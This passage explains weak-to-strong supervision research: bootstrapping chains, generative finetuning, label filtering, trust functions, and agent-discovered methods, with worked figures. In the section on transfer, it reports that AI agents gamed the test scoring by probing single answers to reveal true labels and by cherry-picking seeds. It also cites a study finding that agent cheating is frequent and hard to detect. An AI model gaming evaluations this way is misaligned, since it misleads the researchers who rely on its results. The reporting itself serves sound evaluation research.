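On chess, PGR could exceed 40% when the student was only somewhat larger than its supervisor, but it fell almost to zero when the size gap was widest. *Bootstrapping* replaces that one wide gap with several narrow ones. The smallest model labels puzzles for a slightly larger one, which labels a fresh set for the next, and so on up to the final student.

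A hypothetical example shows why this could work. Suppose the smallest model solves 20% of the puzzles, and three successively larger students have ceilings of 35%, 50% and 65%. If each student recovers 40% of the gap between its immediate supervisor and its own ceiling, they reach 26%, 36% and 47%. The last student has then recovered about 61% of the gap between the smallest model and its own ceiling, even if training it directly on the smallest model's labels would have recovered nothing.

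Burns and colleagues tried bootstrapping, using two intermediate models before each final student. Accuracy then kept rising with student size, whereas it had levelled off with naive finetuning, and the largest students improved the most. In preliminary experiments, bootstrapping helped only slightly on text tasks and not at all in reward modelling. PGR hadn't fallen on those tasks as the gap between supervisor and student widened, so there was little for smaller steps to fix.

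Only the first supervisor in the chain was trained on true labels, so the collapse on chess wasn't inevitable with that supervisor. Much of the problem was the size of the jump from supervisor to student. However, each step used a new set of 50,000 puzzles, so the whole chain learned from three times as many puzzles as a student trained directly. Training the largest model on 150,000 of the smallest model's labels would show whether the extra puzzles mattered.

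### Training on the responses first

In reward modelling, neither the confidence loss nor bootstrapping worked, but *generative finetuning* helped. In this method, the student first learns to predict the text of the conversations. Burns and colleagues trained it on every response in the comparison data, including those people ranked worst, but left out the rankings. They then trained it on the weak labels.

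Giving the students extra training added roughly 10 to 20 points of PGR. The ceiling model received the same training, so the improvement does not merely reflect comparing students that had it with a ceiling that didn't. The improvement supports the idea that the students' representations were part of the problem.

The students may also have learned from the text. Some of the responses came from people or stronger models, so a student could have learned from them what a good answer looks like.

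Adding early stopping based on true labels raised the total recovered to about 30 to 40% of the gap. This method cannot be used in practice, because the weak-to-strong setting has no true labels. The result is still informative as a limit, since more than half of the gap remained even when the student had the right preparation and stopped training at the best point.

### Keeping only the labels most likely to be right

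Another approach is to discard the labels the supervisor is unsure about. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5 to 20% of examples in each class that the supervisor labeled most confidently. This helped when the labels were only about 60% accurate, but stopped helping once accuracy reached about 70 to 80%. They saw the same pattern on text and chess.

The (1 − 2η)² rule for labels with a random error rate of η gives a rough idea why.

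| Accuracy of all 10,000 labels | Worth, in correct labels | Most that the best 1,000 could be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 400 | 1,000 |
| 75% | 2,500 | 1,000 |

When a supervisor is 60% accurate, keeping only the most confident tenth of its labels helps if those labels are more than about 82% accurate. When it is 75% accurate, this can't help even if all of those labels are correct. The exact threshold will differ in practice because real supervisors' errors aren't random, and dropping the doubtful labels might also break up a pattern that the student would otherwise learn. Still, filtering helps near-chance supervisors in particular, which is unusual among these methods.

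Instead of selecting labels by the supervisor's confidence, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a small network, which they call a trust function, to predict from the supervisor's internal activations whether its answer is right. On chess puzzles, Qwen3-0.6B chose the right move only 6.9% of the time, but about 95% of the labels that the trust function selected were correct. Because the supervisor was so rarely right, they would have needed a pool of roughly 690,000 puzzles to collect 50,000 labels of that accuracy.

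They also combined selection with bootstrapping. The table gives accuracy on chess puzzles.

| Labels | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, directly from the 0.6B model | 27.0% | 33.7% | 38.1% |
| Random, through a chain | 30.1% | 34.2% | 39.1% |
| Selected, directly from the 0.6B model | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.1% |
| Selected, through a chain | 36.9% | 40.1% | 48.2% |
| True labels | 36.2% | 37.0% | 40.0% |

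Chaining random labels added at most 3 points. The direct students were already close to the ceiling at the two larger sizes, so there was no collapse for chaining to reverse.

The selected labels beat the true ones for the two larger students. The trust function favoured easier puzzles, and most of the 14-billion-parameter student's advantage over ordinary true labels came from this choice of puzzles. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the same puzzles but used the dataset's own answers, that student still reached 43.6%. It also needed correct moves, because randomly chosen weak labels with the same mix of difficulty gave only 35.9%.

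Selection helped the OLMo2 models much less. The 13-billion-parameter student rose only from 38.3% to 41.5%, with a ceiling of 54.5%. The trust function for chess also needed true labels for puzzles of the same kind, which the confidence loss doesn't require. Someone who has such labels could also train the student on them directly.

### Methods found by AI agents

In a 2026 study at Anthropic, Wen and colleagues had AI agents search for better methods, with Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat supervising Qwen3-4B-Base on chat preferences. The training pairs came from the public datasets HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The test set also included pairs from two other datasets that neither model had trained on.

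Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods:

- naive finetuning on the weak labels
- finetuning on the confident weak labels only
- unsupervised elicitation, which starts from the student's own zero-shot answers
- training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor judge

The best method that people tried reached a PGR of 0.23. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic then set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on the same problem. Each agent had its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague starting direction, and all of them could share findings and submit predictions for scoring. After five days and 800 agent-hours, at a cost of about $18,000, their best method scored 0.97. When the agents weren't given different starting directions, they drifted towards similar ideas and reached almost three times the human score.

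Wen and colleagues give pseudocode for five of the methods, which scored from 0.62 to 0.93. Two of them combine the weak labels with the student's knowledge, but in quite different ways.

**Searching for a consistent direction (PGR 0.93).** This method starts from contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a "truth" direction in a model's activations without using labels. A model that ranks response A above response B should still do so when the two appear in the opposite order.

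1. Show the student each pair in both orders and record its internal activations.
2. At each layer, fit a simple classifier whose answers to the two orders are consistent with each other. Keep the layer where this works best.
3. The classifier sorts the pairs into two groups but can't tell which group means "A is better". Choose the reading that agrees with most of the weak labels.
4. Resample the training pairs. Where the classifier and the supervisor agree, weight the pair by the more confident of the two. Where they disagree, give it very little weight.
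5. Finetune the student for one pass on the resampled pairs, with the supervisor's soft labels.
6. Make small random changes to the student's added weights and move towards the changes that make its answers more confident and more consistent between orders. This step uses 200 unlabelled training pairs at a time.
7. Repeat with 16 random seeds and combine the predictions, dropping the most extreme ones.

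The consistency score in step 6 is 1 − |p₁ − (1 − p₂)|, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities the student gives to the first-listed response in the two orders. A student that gives 0.9 and then 0.1 scores 1. A student that gives 0.9 both times, favouring whichever response comes first, scores 0.2.

The method uses the weak labels in steps 3, 4 and 5 to choose the direction, help pick the training pairs, and provide the targets for a single pass. The rest of the method relies on the student's own activations and answers.

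**Estimating when the supervisor is wrong (PGR 0.78).** The second method treats the true labels as unknown and estimates them.

1. Ask the untrained student which response is better, with several differently worded prompts and both orders. The average answer becomes its prior opinion, and the spread shows how stable that opinion is.
2. Estimate how often the supervisor is right on different kinds of pair. The estimate depends on the supervisor's confidence, the student's opinion, how stable that opinion is, and whether the two agree.
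3. Combine the weak label and the student's opinion by Bayes' rule.
4. Finetune the student on the combined probabilities, use its new predictions to revise the estimates, and repeat once more.

If the student gives A a 70% chance of being better but the weak label is B, the result depends on how reliable the supervisor seems to be on such pairs.

| Supervisor's estimated accuracy | Combined probability that A is better |
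|---|---|
| 80% | 37% |
| 60% | 61% |
| 50% | 70% |

When the supervisor is reliable, its label outweighs the student's own prediction. As the supervisor's accuracy approaches chance, the label loses its influence and the student trains on its own predictions. This is sensible, but it means that with a very poor supervisor, the method can do no better than the student's zero-shot answers.

### How far the new methods transfer

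The 0.97 figure calls for some caution because the agents could submit as many predictions as they liked and see the score each time, which let them use the test set to guide their search. Some agents tried many random seeds, kept the model that happened to score highest and used it to train the next one. Others changed their answer on a single test item and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the true label. Anthropic disqualified the entries in which it detected such cheating.

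Picking the best of many models also inflates the score, even without cheating. With a 20-point gap and 2,000 test items, one standard error in accuracy is about 5 points of PGR, and the top scorer among 100 equally good models could land about 13 points above their average by chance. That could explain a rise from 0.84 to 0.97, but not one from 0.23.

Testing the methods on new tasks is a better check. Wen and colleagues applied two of them to judging mathematical answers and computer code, adjusting the settings but not the methods. Anthropic reports that the best method achieved a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, and that the code score was still double the human baseline. The second-best method scored 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code. This method relied heavily on the student's zero-shot predictions, which were much weaker on code than on maths.

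The production test failed for a similar reason. Wen and colleagues applied the estimation method that had scored 0.78 to Claude Sonnet 4 and a dataset of helpfulness preferences. The gain of 0.5 points was within the noise. The model's initial preferences between responses were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers had asked it only to answer A or B, so letting it reason first might have produced a stronger signal.

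Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the 0.97 result. One of the 13 research tasks in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) is based on the same environment, but the paper measures how often agents cheat. Cheating was frequent enough to matter but hard to spot, since the median across the 169 runs collected was one offending command among 264.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports more encouraging results on transfer. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods to reduce ten known problems, such as deception and flattery, and the best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Those problems don't involve a weak supervisor, so the result is weak evidence about whether the Qwen methods would still work with a larger student.

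### Whether the weak labels were needed

A student can have a high PGR without learning much from the weak labels if it was already far ahead of its supervisor before training. The general-knowledge results from Uzunoğlu and colleagues show how large that head start can be. Their supervisors were small models not finetuned on true labels. The accuracies are averages over five multiple-choice tests, and the PGR columns are computed from them.

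| Student | Supervisor | Student before training | After naive finetuning | Ceiling | PGR before training | PGR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 43.1% | 65.1% | 69.3% | 73.8% | 72% | 85% |
| OLMo2-13B | 43.1% | 73.8% | 74.7% | 81.2% | 81% | 83% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.6% | 72.0% | 78.5% | 80.6% | 69% | 93% |
| Qwen3-14B | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.0% | 78% | 97% |

The OLMo2-13B student has a PGR of 83%, but training on weak labels added less than one point of accuracy. The same could be true of some of OpenAI's best text results. For OpenAI's largest models, prompting with five correctly labelled examples did about as well as full finetuning on many tasks. But finetuning with weak labels and the confidence loss generally beat prompting with weakly labelled examples, so the training probably helped.

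Selecting better labels helped the OLMo2-13B student much more. With the trust function, it reached 80.9%, almost its ceiling. Labels from a 1-billion-parameter supervisor could still improve the student a lot, though a random sample of them had mostly failed to do so.

A poor zero-shot score doesn't prove that the labels were needed either. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) trains a model on labels the model generates itself, chosen to be consistent with one another. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, this method matched training on true labels. Yet zero-shot accuracy on these benchmarks was often no better than guessing, even with a carefully tuned prompt. The method came closer to the ceiling with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than with an 8-billion one, as one would expect if it depends on abilities the model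 already has.

A fair test of a weak supervisor needs comparisons with both the prompted student and the best unsupervised method. In the Anthropic study, the researchers' unsupervised method scored no higher than 0.23. The weak labels may therefore have mattered, but the agents' methods also extract the student's knowledge far more thoroughly than that baseline did.

The 0.93 method might work even with very poor labels. Suppose its internal classifier separates the pairs with 80% accuracy and the supervisor is right 52% of the time, with unrelated errors. They would then agree on 51.2% of pairs, which with 10,000 pairs is more than two standard errors above one half, so the weak labels would select the correct reading about 99% of the time. Almost any supervisor above chance can provide enough information to choose between two readings. Poor labels would still harm the resampling and the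 training pass, so it isn't clear how much of the 0.93 would remain.

Another of the agents' methods supports the opposite conclusion. It trains the student on the half of the weak labels with the highest confidence, then continues on all of them at a lower learning rate. It uses no zero-shot answers and doesn't search the student's activations, yet it scored 0.68. If that score holds up on fresh data, the half-billion-parameter supervisor's labels contained far more useful information than naive finetuning extracted. However, that supervisor was better than chance by design, and the same schedule might not help when the supervisor is no better than chance.

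Weak labels may be most useful for identifying which of the student's concepts to apply. In stress tests from March 2026, Anthropic found that no technique was reliable across three difficult conditions, including cases where some other feature stands out more in the model than the truth does. An unsupervised method can settle on that feature and apply it with perfect consistency. Labels from a supervisor only slightly more accurate than chance could steer the student away from it, provided the supervisor doesn't rely on the same feature. For example, if the student has settled on response length, a tiny model that also judges responses by length would reinforce the mistake.
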